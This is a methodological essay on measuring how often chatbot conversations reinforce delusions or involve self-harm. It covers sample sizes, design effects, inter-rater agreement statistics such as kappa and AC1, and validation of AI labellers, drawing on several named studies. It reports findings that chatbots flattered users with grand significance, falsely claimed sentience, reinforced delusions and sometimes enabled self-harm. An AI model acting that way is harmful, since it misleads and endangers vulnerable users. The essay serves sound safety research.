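2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining conversations for the three kinds of disempowerment potential and the four amplifying factors. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred.
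3. Opus 4.5 wrote a structured summary of the relevant behaviour in each conversation.
4. Software grouped similar summaries, and a language model described each group.

The screener also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because the researchers think a chatbot shouldn't empower someone to pursue harmful goals. This is reasonable for a study of empowerment, but it narrows what the rates cover. It could exclude a conversation in which a deluded user plans revenge on an imagined persecutor, which many readers would want a rate of harmful conversations to include.

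The published rates come from the second stage. The last two stages use the methods of Clio, Anthropic's system for bulk analysis. Clio converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then groups similar conversations using k-means, a standard method for sorting such lists into a chosen number of groups.

Clio has four privacy protections. The model leaves private details out of its summaries of conversations and, later, out of its descriptions of groups. Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and a final check by a model removes descriptions that still contain private information. (*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, questions how well this works.)

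These protections limit what the researchers can check. Nobody read the 1.5 million sampled conversations, so the researchers could not compare the labels with human judgment. They tested the classifiers on rated conversations instead, and found that the screener kept almost 90% of those with moderate or severe signs. Removing small groups also means that a rare pattern can count towards a rate without appearing in any description.

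The sample gives these results, where the number of cases is the rate multiplied by the sample size.

| Label | Rate | Approximate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 | 1,140 |
| Severe value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
| Severe action distortion potential | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |
| Actualized reality distortion | 0.048% | 720 |
| Actualized action distortion | 0.018% | 270 |
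| Actualized value judgment distortion | None found | 0 |

Milder cases were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind of potential. Among the amplifying factors, severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, attachment in 1 in 1,200, dependence in 1 in 2,500 and treating Claude as an authority in 1 in 3,900.

The researchers found about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, so the 720 actualized cases are about a tenth of them. For action distortion, the 270 actualized cases are 2% of about 13,200. The codebook's stricter rule for actions may explain part of this gap.

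The paper reports moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development. (The chart in Anthropic's summary gives about 9.5% for relationships.) Software development accounts for about 40% of Claude's conversations, so a chatbot with the same rate for each topic but fewer programmers among its users would have a higher overall rate than Claude's.

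These topics can't be used as strata as they are, because one conversation can belong to several. The five most common alone add up to about 135% of conversations. A researcher who multiplied each topic's rate by its share and added the results would count some conversations more than once.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. They call 100 million conservative because ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users. However, the rate behind this figure comes from Claude, and they expect rates to vary substantially between companies, so the 76,000 illustrates the possible scale and is not an estimate for ChatGPT.

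### How many conversations are enough

For rare events, precision depends mostly on the number of cases found. If the true rate is 0.076%, a random sample of 10,000 conversations will contain about eight cases. The intervals below use the Wilson method and assume perfect labels and independent conversations.

| Conversations | Expected cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 0.041% to 0.158% |
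| 100,000 | 76 | 0.061% to 0.095% |
| 1,499,397 | 1,140 | 0.072% to 0.081% |

With 10,000 conversations, a researcher couldn't distinguish a rate of 1 in 2,400 from one of 1 in 650. The sample would be large enough to show that the rate is well below 1%, but not to show whether a new safeguard had cut it by a third.

A useful approximation for the margin of error, as a fraction of the rate, is

relative margin = 1.96 / √(number of cases)

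With eight cases, the margin of error is about 69% either way, and with 1,140 it is about 6%. The formula is rough below about 30 cases, where the interval is noticeably lopsided, but it's good enough for planning.

A researcher can also start with the margin of error and calculate the sample size. For a margin of 10%, the sample needs (1.96 / 0.1)² = 384 cases. At a rate of 0.076%, finding that many takes 384 / 0.00076, or about 505,000 conversations. At 1 in 6,000, the rate for severe action distortion potential, it takes 2.3 million. The sample of 1.5 million therefore leaves a margin of about 12% for that label. Halving any of these margins takes four times as many conversations.

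Small samples can also miss a problem entirely. If the true rate is 1 in 6,000, a sample of 10,000 conversations will contain no cases about 19% of the time. When a sample of n conversations has no cases, the upper end of the 95% interval is roughly 3 / n. Finding none in 10,000 is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 0.03%, or up to 30,000 cases a day for a product with 100 million conversations a day.

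By the same rule, finding no actualized value judgment distortion in 1.5 million conversations would put its rate below 1 in 500,000 if the classifier could recognise every case. But Sharma and colleagues had no positive examples to test it on, and users rarely say that they have adopted a chatbot's values, so finding none is much weaker evidence than the sample size suggests.

### Several conversations from one user

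The intervals above are valid only if each conversation is independent of the others. But if a user believes that neighbours are spying on him, several of his conversations may get the same label. Ten flagged conversations from one person provide less information about how common the problem is than ten from different people.

Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

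Here m is the average number of sampled conversations per user, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the labels are within one user's conversations. ρ is 0 when the label on one conversation doesn't help predict the labels on the user's others, and 1 when all of a user's conversations get the same label. For a rare pattern, ρ is roughly the chance that a second conversation by the same user is a case, given that the first is.

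Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent conversations that would give an equally precise estimate. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, so applying the formula to their sample requires assuming values for m and ρ.

| m | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% interval for 0.076% |
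|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 1 | 1,499,000 | 0.072% to 0.081% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1,071,000 | 0.071% to 0.081% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3 | 500,000 | 0.069% to 0.084% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 143,000 | 0.063% to 0.092% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic for a random sample of a company's traffic. If the company draws one conversation in 100, someone who had 40 that week will usually appear once or not at all. Clustering matters more when researchers analyse a whole collection, such as WildChat, with its five conversations per address, or all the conversations of a small number of people.

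The formula works best when users contribute similar numbers of conversations. If a few contribute far more than the rest, using the simple average for m understates the uncertainty in the rate. The researcher should then replace m with an average that gives more weight to heavy users, found by squaring each user's number of conversations, adding the squares and dividing by the total number of conversations. A researcher with account identifiers can instead draw users repeatedly at random from the sample, keeping all of each user's conversations together, and measure how much the rate varies between draws.

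The design effect also multiplies the sample size a study needs, so a study that would need 505,000 independent conversations needs about 1.5 million if the design effect is 3. Drawing one conversation per user avoids the problem, but to estimate a rate per conversation, the researcher must then weight each conversation by the number its user had.

### Donated logs from people who were harmed

In March 2026, Moore and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, analysed a very different sample of 19 people. They used an online survey, the Human Line Project (a support group for people harmed by AI) and journalists to find people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They publicised the survey on social media, through public announcements and by word of mouth. Relatives supplied some of the logs, which allowed the study to include a person who died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

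The researchers excluded logs that were in other languages, had hard-to-process formats, or showed no signs of delusion. People who still believed what a chatbot had told them were unlikely to volunteer, since they wouldn't see themselves as harmed. The donated logs could also be incomplete, and five of the 19 contained only one conversation.

The frequencies in the remaining 391,562 messages are far higher than anything in company traffic.

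| Pattern | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot reflects the user's statements back | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot misrepresents itself as sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| User expresses suicidal or self-harm thoughts | 69 messages |
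| User expresses violent thoughts | 82 messages |

The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of messages about suicide or self-harm, and encouraged or enabled self-harm after 9.9%. Two people read every message that the classifier flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts and removed the false alarms. The researchers relied on the classifier for the other patterns, although its agreement with human labels was only moderate.

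Two of the 19 people contributed 48% of the messages (121,415 and 67,759). Suppose a pattern appears in 90% of the messages in those two logs and 60% in each of the other 17. Pooling all the messages would give a rate of 74%, but averaging the 19 people's rates would give 63%. Moore and colleagues average people's rates in their chart of the main categories so that two people don't dominate it.

With an average of 20,609 messages per person and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is about 2,062, so the 391,562 messages would give about as much information as 190 independent ones. Allowing for the unequal size of the logs reduces this to about 65. More messages from the same people would hardly improve the estimate, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of people divided by ρ, or 19 / 0.1 = 190.

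Even a larger study of this kind couldn't estimate the population rate of harm, because everyone in it would have reported harm. Excluding logs without signs of delusion also guarantees that every remaining log has some.

The study also can't show which patterns are dangerous without data on how common they are among unharmed users. Chatbots claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented themselves as sentient in 18 of the 19 logs. But if, for example, 95% of harmed users and 95% of unharmed users had seen such claims, users who saw them would be no more likely to be harmed than users who didn't.

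| Users who have seen the claims | Harmed among them | Harmed among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 95, or 0.19% | 5 of 950,000, or 0.0005% |
| 950,000 | 95, or 0.01% | 5 of 50,000, or 0.01% |

In the first row, users who have seen the claims are about 360 times as likely to be harmed as other users, while in the second they are no more likely to be harmed. The result of 18 logs out of 19 is consistent with both rows.

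Logs from similar users who weren't harmed would help to tell these situations apart. Epidemiologists call this kind of comparison a case-control study. It can show whether a pattern is more common among people who were harmed, but not how many people are harmed, because the researchers decide how many harmed and unharmed people to include.

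## Measuring agreement between human labellers

People need to label at least part of the sample, even if an AI model labels the rest, because human labels are the standard for judging the model's mistakes. But two people who read the same conversation may disagree about whether it shows delusional thinking, which makes that standard uncertain. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which people who label the same items independently give the same labels, usually corrected for chance agreement.

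### Writing and testing a codebook

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Draft the codebook, with a definition of each label, examples that fit it, and examples that nearly fit but don't.
2. Have at least two people label the same items without seeing each other's answers or a model's.
3. Calculate agreement separately for each label, before anyone discusses the items.
4. Go through the disagreements and work out whether a rule was missing, a rule was unclear or someone misread the text.
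5. Revise the codebook.
6. Repeat the test on fresh items.

The last step needs fresh items because the labellers remember their decisions about the old ones and would agree on those even if the new rules were useless. Researchers often settle the remaining disagreements by majority vote or discussion, which is a sensible way to produce final labels. But they still have to calculate agreement from the labels people gave independently, because agreement is always 100% once the disagreements are settled.

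In the 19-person study by Moore and colleagues, five researchers first read samples of the logs and three complete logs. The team then drew up 53 codes and cut them to 28 over three rounds of labelling and revision. Each code has a written description and up to 12 examples, with reasons why each example does or doesn't fit. The code for suicidal thoughts requires an explicit statement about the present or future. It excludes jokes such as "I died laughing", and one of its negative examples is a song lyric about hanging.

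Rules like these make agreement easier, but they also change what the label covers. A user who writes only that they wanted to die last year doesn't count under this code. In an extreme case, a codebook that counted only messages containing the word "suicide" would produce almost perfect agreement but miss everyone who used a euphemism. High agreement shows that people can apply a definition consistently, but not that the definition captures the harm.

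### Five ways to measure agreement

Suppose two people read the same 1,000 conversations and each flags 10 as showing suicidal planning. Five conversations appear in both sets of 10.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A does not flag | 5 | 985 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

**Percent agreement** is the share of items to which both people give the same label:

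agreement = (5 + 985) / 1,000 = 99%

This sounds excellent, but nearly all of it comes from conversations that neither person flagged.

**Cohen's kappa** allows for the agreement that A and B would reach by chance if each flagged the same number of conversations but picked them at random. They would both flag a conversation with probability 0.01 × 0.01 and both leave it unflagged with probability 0.99 × 0.99, so:

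chance agreement = 0.0001 + 0.9801 = 0.9802

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) = 0.495

If A and B flagged conversations at random, they would still agree on 98.02% of them, so they could beat chance by at most 1.98 percentage points. They beat it by 0.98 points, about half the maximum, which gives a kappa of about 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for three or more labellers.

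**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is 10 / 1,000 = 0.01. Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 2,000 would differ, here 0.0198, so alpha is also 0.495. Alpha has the advantage of handling several labellers, missing labels and ordered levels. For example, a researcher using a scale from none to severe can treat "mild" against "moderate" as a smaller disagreement than "none" against "severe".

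**Gwet's AC1**, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same form as kappa but a different allowance for chance. If q is the average share of items that the labellers flag, here 0.01, then:

chance agreement = 2 × q × (1 − q) = 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198

AC1 = (0.99 − 0.0198) / (1 − 0.0198) = 0.99

**Positive agreement** ignores the conversations that neither person flagged:

positive agreement = 2 × flagged by both / (flagged by A + flagged by B) = 2 × 5 / (10 + 10) = 50%

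In other words, if A flags a conversation, there is a 50% chance that B flagged it too.

The same two labellers therefore have an agreement score of 99%, 0.495, 0.99 or 50%, depending on the formula. A company could truthfully publish 99% or 0.99 to reassure people, and a critic could truthfully cite 0.495 or 50%.

### The dispute over kappa for rare events

Cohen's kappa is by far the best-known chance-corrected measure. According to Xie (2013), Cohen's 1960 paper was cited more than 3,300 times between 1994 and 2009, over ten times as often as the paper behind the next most popular index. But statisticians have long argued about the "kappa paradox", in which percent agreement is very high and kappa is mediocre, as in the case above.

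Gwet objects to how kappa allows for chance agreement. In the example, kappa is calculated as if chance alone would produce 98% agreement, but A and B aren't guessing when they both leave a recipe request unflagged. *Measuring agreement among several raters* reports his argument that kappa calculates chance agreement from all the labels, although people don't assign most of them by chance. Gwet also holds that chance agreement should never exceed 50%, and in AC1 it never does.

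Several applied papers favour Gwet's AC1 over Cohen's kappa. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 after testing both measures on three people's ratings of 57 clinical trials. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, tests them on psychiatric diagnoses. For schizoid personality disorder, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of patients. Their kappas ranged from 0.565 to 1 and their AC1 values from 0.757 to 1, which the paper considers more in line with the raw agreement.

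Vach and Gerke (2023) disagree in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, pointing out that AC1 can be well above zero when there is no association between two people's labels. In the last row below, for example, A and B each flag 10 conversations but have none in common.

| Flags per person, out of 1,000 | Flagged by both | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
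| 500 | 495 | 99% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 99% |
| 10 | 5 | 99% | 0.49 | 0.99 | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 98% | −0.01 | 0.98 | 0% |

Labellers A and B flagged entirely different conversations as showing suicidal planning, yet AC1 is still 0.98. This is a serious defect in AC1 when the aim is to find out whether people can recognise these cases.

Supporters of AC1 can correctly reply that kappa depends on how common the cases are as well as on the labellers' skill. Suppose two labellers each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and make their mistakes independently. Only the share of true cases changes between the rows of this table.

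| True cases | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.63 | 0.65 | 78% |
| 10% | 93% | 0.62 | 0.92 | 66% |
| 1% | 96% | 0.22 | 0.96 | 24% |

In this example, kappa falls from 0.63 to 0.22 although both labellers are as accurate as before. Gwet's AC1 also changes, rising from 0.65 to 0.96. *Prospective Field Validation of the START:AV*, a Dutch study of risk assessment in secure youth care, prefers AC1 because it supposedly stays stable when prevalence varies.

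The lower kappa in the bottom row also reflects a real problem. When only 1% of conversations are cases, most of the conversations each labeller flags are false alarms, and the two labellers' false alarms are mostly different conversations. Their lists therefore overlap very little, which matters a great deal if a study bases its prevalence figure on the number of conversations one labeller flagged.

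When events are rare, kappa and positive agreement are nearly equal (0.495 and 50% in the first example, 0.22 and 24% here). Kappa is then roughly the share of flagged items that the labellers have in common, which helps explain the paradox. It is a poor measure of a labeller's general skill but a reasonable measure of what readers of a prevalence figure need to know.

Positive agreement is easier to explain, but its meaning also depends on how often the labellers flag items. Two labellers who each flagged half of all items at random would have a positive agreement of about 50%, so a score of 50% would be no better than chance. If they each flagged 1% at random, their positive agreement would be about 1%, so 50% would be far better than chance.

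### What a reader should ask for

The table of counts for each label is the most useful thing a study can publish, because readers can calculate every other statistic from it. If a study has room for only two numbers, positive agreement and kappa are the best choice for a rare harm. Readers should be suspicious of a study that reports percent agreement or AC1 alone.

Kappa also depends on which items people labelled. Researchers often add likely cases to the test set, since 1,000 random conversations might contain only ten. This is a good way to test whether people can recognise a pattern, but the resulting kappa doesn't apply to ordinary traffic, as the last table shows. Researchers should either report agreement on a random sample separately or weight the items to match their shares of the population.

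Kappa is also imprecise when labellers flag few conversations. In the first example, A and B labelled 1,000 conversations but flagged only 15 between them. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval for kappa of about 0.22 to 0.77, and even that is rough with so few flags. Estimating kappa precisely for a rare label may require several thousand conversations, or a test set with extra likely cases, weighted to correct for the oversampling.

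Words like "moderate" and "substantial" are less informative than they seem. Many papers take them from a scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, who call a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cutoffs were arbitrary. Krippendorff is stricter and advises against drawing conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67. A reliability of 0.61 can therefore be "substantial" in one paper and too low to use in another. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also warns against applying the Landis and Koch labels to AC1, because AC1 values aren't comparable with kappa values.

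### OpenAI's clinicians

Alongside its October 2025 estimates, OpenAI reported how often psychiatrists and psychologists agreed on whether a chatbot's reply was desirable. They reviewed more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health situations and agreed 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability.

The 71% to 77% agreement is relevant to the clinicians' finding that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o. It doesn't measure how well clinicians can tell whether a user shows signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent. OpenAI's prevalence estimates depend on that judgment, and the post gives no human agreement figure for it.

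OpenAI also doesn't correct the figure for chance agreement. The correction depends on how often clinicians called a reply undesirable, which isn't in the post, but a few possible rates show how much it matters.

| Share of replies each clinician calls undesirable | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

If clinicians disliked half of the replies, their agreement beyond chance was about as good as that of A and B, who agreed 99% of the time. If they disliked a fifth, they may have agreed little more often than they would have by chance.

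### The 19-person study

Moore and colleagues give far more detail. For each of their 28 codes, they took 10 messages that their AI labeller had marked as matches and 10 random messages, 560 in all. Three people from a team of seven labelled each message. The human labellers saw the message, the three before it and the description of the code, but not the AI labeller's answer.

Fleiss' kappa was 0.613 with all the codes pooled, so it partly reflects agreement that some codes are more common than others. The 28 separate kappas average 0.53 and vary widely.

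| Code | All three people agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| User expresses isolation | 95% | 0.93 |
| Chatbot discourages self-harm | 95% | 0.93 |
| User expresses suicidal thoughts | 90% | 0.86 |
| Chatbot misrepresents itself as sentient | 85% | 0.79 |
| User endorses a delusion | 65% | 0.53 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 60% | 0.38 |
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user | 60% | 0.17 |
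| Chatbot dismisses counterevidence | 80% | −0.07 |

Labellers agreed well about explicit statements, such as a user saying they want to die, but much less about tone and implication. The code for grand significance is a particular worry because it produced one of the study's most striking results, that it matched 37.5% of chatbot messages. None of the 20 test messages for that code was marked as a match by all three labellers.

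The paper reports two sets of agreement figures for the code covering chatbots that misrepresent their abilities. The discussion gives 0.45 between people and 0.08 between the model and people, while the appendix gives 0.384 and 0.250. The difference may come from an earlier round of labelling. Agreement is low enough in both sets that a frequency for this code is hard to trust.

The last row of the table is a real example of the kappa paradox. All three people said no to 16 of the 20 messages, and on each of the other four, only one person said yes. No two people said yes to the same message, so positive agreement is zero and kappa is slightly negative. Twenty messages are too few to conclude that the code is unusable. If a second person had said yes to one of those four messages, kappa would have been 0.13.

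The 280 random messages are more informative as a group because nobody chose them for being likely matches. All three people said yes to 13 and no to 233, two said yes to 12, and only one said yes to 22. These counts give 92% agreement between any two people, a kappa of 0.555, an AC1 of 0.90 and a positive agreement of 60%. A reader given only the AC1 would not know that when one person saw a match, there was a 40% chance that another didn't.

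All seven labellers had co-written the paper and knew the codebook well. Outsiders working only from the written definitions might well agree less. The two who checked the flagged messages about suicidal and violent thoughts discussed their disagreements until they agreed. This makes the final counts more careful, but it doesn't show how often another pair would have reached the same counts.

### An audit of simulated delusional chats

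In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT with an AI model playing the user. The 56 conversations began with prompts about topics such as conspiracy theories or signs of mania, and each ran for 20 turns. Two undergraduate research assistants graded every reply for eight behaviours. The table gives Cohen's kappa for their agreement on whether a behaviour was present in a reply.

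| Behaviour | Kappa between the two people |
|---|---|
| Refers the user to help | 0.730 |
| Reinforces a delusion | 0.483 |
| Escalates the story or emotion | 0.446 |
| De-escalates | 0.391 |
| Pushes back | 0.244 |
| Flatters the user | 0.195 |
| Redirects to a safer topic | 0.195 |
| Gives harmful advice | 0.128 |

Labellers again agreed most on the concrete behaviour. They can tell fairly easily when a chatbot gives someone a crisis line number, but to decide whether a suggestion is "potentially harmful" they have to predict what the user will do with it.

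Harmful advice was also the least common of the four negative behaviours, which would tend to lower its kappa. But rarity can't fully explain the low agreement, because the two labellers hardly agreed on flattery either, and flattery was common. ChatGPT-5 averaged nearly one instance per reply in the ordinary chat interface.

The paper thanks 17 assistants, so the "two people" were probably different pairs for different conversations. If so, the kappa of 0.128 could combine pairs who agreed well with pairs who didn't agree at all. Despite the low agreement, the paper's main comparisons between models come out the same whichever person's grades it uses. People who disagree about individual replies can still agree that one model behaves worse than another, but their grades are a weak basis for estimating how often a model gives harmful advice.

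### A poor codebook or a difference of judgment

Two careful labellers may disagree about a conversation because the codebook leaves a situation out, defines two labels that overlap or uses a word that people understand differently. The remedy is to improve the codebook and train labellers better. They may also disagree because, although both understand the rule and the text, they have different views of what counts as dangerous or acceptable. More training may then make them give the same label, but it won't show which of them was right.

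Much of the disagreement in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* looks like the first kind. Its codebook gives each behaviour one line, and harmful advice is defined only as potentially harmful advice or suggestions. When only one labeller marked harmful advice, the other had often marked the same passage as reinforcing a delusion, so both had noticed the same problem but labelled it differently. Kappa rose from a pooled 0.415 to 0.500 when labellers only had to say whether a reply contained any positive or any negative behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues think more training and fewer overlapping behaviours would help.

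Moore and colleagues found simple mistakes when they reviewed some of their disagreements. One labeller had marked a message as discouraging violence towards others, although the chatbot was asking a suicidal user to put down a knife. Other cases were harder to judge. In one, the chatbot told a user that they would one day perform a "resurrection" on a human body. One of the three labellers thought this encouraged self-harm, presumably because someone must die before they can be resurrected. Moore and colleagues weren't sure that the passage was about the user's own body.

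The best evidence for the second kind of disagreement comes from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising and discussing their differences, then rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. They used eight five-point scales with detailed descriptions.

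The psychiatrists' reliability was still poor. The paper mainly uses the intraclass correlation to measure agreement, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales, below the usual minimum of 0.40 for acceptable reliability. The psychiatrists differed most over replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least over replies about ADHD.

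Agreement was lowest on "boundaries", meaning how clearly the chatbot explained its limits. Psychiatrist C gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5, while psychiatrist A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. In interviews afterwards, C said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be offering therapy. Both positions are reasonable, and neither psychiatrist had misunderstood the replies.

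Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve such disagreements. This seems too strong. If a codebook required an explicit reminder, A and C would probably agree on nearly every reply. They would still disagree about whether the reminder matters, so the resulting rate would measure how often chatbots give one, and readers would have to decide whether its absence is a failure.

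There are other reasons for caution about the study. It had only three psychiatrists, whom the researchers chose to be different from one another. The intraclass correlation has a weakness like kappa's, because it falls when the replies vary little in quality. The psychiatrists' scores typically differed from their average by only about half a point. The paper also says that 5 is the best score on every scale, but later treats high scores on its two harm scales as meaning more harm. C, the psychiatrist who was strictest about boundaries, gave average scores above 4.7 on those scales. If 5 was the best score, C considered the replies almost harmless, which doesn't fit the paper's account of C as consistently the most demanding.

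Still, psychiatrists often disagree about patients, so close agreement about chat messages would be surprising. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, in which kappas ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Labelling a log can be easier than diagnosing a patient if the label concerns only what the text says, as the 0.86 for explicit suicidal thoughts suggests, but a label like "possible signs of psychosis or mania" is closer to a diagnosis.

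Researchers can partly separate the two explanations. If a revised codebook raises agreement on fresh items, the old one caused at least some of the disagreement. If people change their answers once someone points out a rule, they had probably overlooked it. If one labeller consistently scores higher than another, that suggests they have different standards. Psychiatrist A scored replies higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%, and random slips would have produced a more even split. Researchers can also give people some of the same items again weeks later, because someone who contradicts their own earlier labels is unlikely to be applying a firm principle.

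### What disagreement does to a prevalence figure

In the earlier example, A and B each flagged 10 of 1,000 conversations, and five of these were the same. Both would report a prevalence of 1%, but their matching totals don't by themselves confirm that figure. How to interpret it depends on why they disagreed about the ten conversations that only one of them flagged.

If the disagreements are mistakes, there is a true number of cases and both labellers measured it badly. If all their mistakes were false alarms, the five conversations they both flagged would be the only real cases, and the true rate would be 0.5%. If they raised no false alarms but both missed cases, the true rate would be higher. B flagged five of A's 10 cases, which suggests that B finds about half of all cases. Since B found 10, there would be about 20 in total, a rate of 2%. This assumes that A and B miss cases independently.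 If both tend to miss the same subtle ones, the rate would be higher still. The same counts are therefore compatible with rates at least four times apart, and a better codebook or a more careful third reader could narrow the range.

If A and B have different standards, there may be no single true rate. The prevalence is 0.5% if a case counts only when both would flag it, 1% by either person's standard alone, and 1.5% if one person's flag is enough. Averaging their labels wouldn't help, because the result would follow a standard that neither of them holds.

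The random messages in the 19-person study show the size of this effect in real data.

| Rule for counting a match | Matches among 280 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three people say yes | 13 | 4.6% |
| At least two say yes | 25 | 8.9% |
| At least one says yes | 47 | 16.8% |

These rates combine 28 codes, so only the comparison between the rates matters. With the same messages, labellers and codebook, the loosest rule gives a rate 3.6 times as high as the strictest rule does. Most studies use the middle rule, a majority vote, and publish only the rate it gives.

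When labellers differ as much as the psychiatrists did, the choice of labeller can affect the result even more than the rule does. If a score of 2 or lower on boundaries counted as a failure, C would mark at least 92% of replies as failures and A would mark almost none. A company that replaced A with C would therefore report a far higher failure rate, even with the same chatbot and codebook.

Studies should publish the rate under more than one rule for combining labellers' judgements and say which rule the headline figure uses. The right choice depends on what the figure is for. Someone deciding how many crisis counsellors to hire might count every conversation that worries at least one clinician, while someone claiming that a chatbot caused severe harm should probably count only those on which the clinicians agree.

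## Checking an AI model as labeller

Once people have labelled some conversations, researchers can measure how often an AI classifier gives the same labels. They call this test validation, and the human-labelled conversations are the validation set. When a pattern occurs in only one conversation in a thousand, a validation set that is too small or drawn from the wrong conversations can make a poor classifier look good.

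### Designing the test

Suppose a classifier reads 100,000 conversations and flags 200 for suicidal planning, and people have time to read 1,000 conversations. A random 1,000 would include only about two flagged conversations, which is far too few. A better plan is to read all 200 flagged conversations and a random 800 of the rest.

| Group | Read by people | True cases found | Estimated true cases in the group |
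|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (200) | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Not flagged (99,800) | 800 | 1 | 125 |

The classifier's precision is 120 / 200 = 60%. The one case among the 800 represents about 125 missed cases, so the estimated sensitivity is 120 / 245 = 49%. But one case in 800 is compatible with anything from about 3 to 695 missed cases, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 15% to 98%.

Researchers can calculate in advance how many unflagged conversations people need to read. If people find no cases among n unflagged conversations, the classifier has probably missed at most 3 × 99,800 / n. The classifier found 120 cases, so it found at least half of all cases if it missed no more than 120. To show this, people would have to read about 2,500 unflagged conversations and find no cases.

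The calculation also has to allow for human mistakes. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built AI scanners that look for faults in tests of AI systems, such as a leaked answer. To rule out a fault rate of 5%, a perfect reader would have to find no faults in 3 / 0.05 = 60 transcripts. Mohl and colleagues ask for about 75 when people do the reading, because they assume that human readers catch only 80% of faults. For a pattern that occurs once in a thousand conversations, the same calculation gives 3,750 conversations.

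The classifier's scores can reduce the work of checking it. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a model to find harm to pregnant women and fetuses in police crash reports, checks many of the reports with intermediate scores and a random selection of those with very high or very low scores. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests a similar idea by simulation, for a classifier that looks for rare paragraphs about wages. Drawing 60 items from each of ten score groups, and weighting the results by each group's true share of the data, cut the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. The method works less well if the classifier gives some true cases a very low score, because each one found in that group carries a very large weight.

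The validation conversations should come from the population that the published rate describes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. The team measures the classifier's errors on items drawn by the same random procedure as the main sample, because a classifier may make more mistakes on risky content than on ordinary content.

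Researchers also need to validate the classifier on conversations they didn't use to write the prompt. People who write prompts fix the mistakes they see, so a classifier usually does better on the conversations used to write its prompt than on new ones. Mohl and colleagues developed their scanners on one set of transcripts, froze the scanners, and tested them on 742 other transcripts. Real faults were so rare that they added artificial ones to the development set, but they left these out of the test. That seems sensible, because invented cases can help someone write a prompt but can't show how it performs on real conversations.

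The human labellers shouldn't see the classifier's answers, because someone who sees "severe" next to a conversation may look for reasons to agree. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a study of AI security incidents, uses blind labelling so that the human labels don't repeat the classifier's mistakes. The graders in the scanner study could see the scanners' output during the final test, which may have raised agreement. Seeing the output also helped, because the scanners found some faults that people struggled to find unaided. Labellers could get both advantages by recording their own answer before seeing the classifier's, then noting any change of mind.

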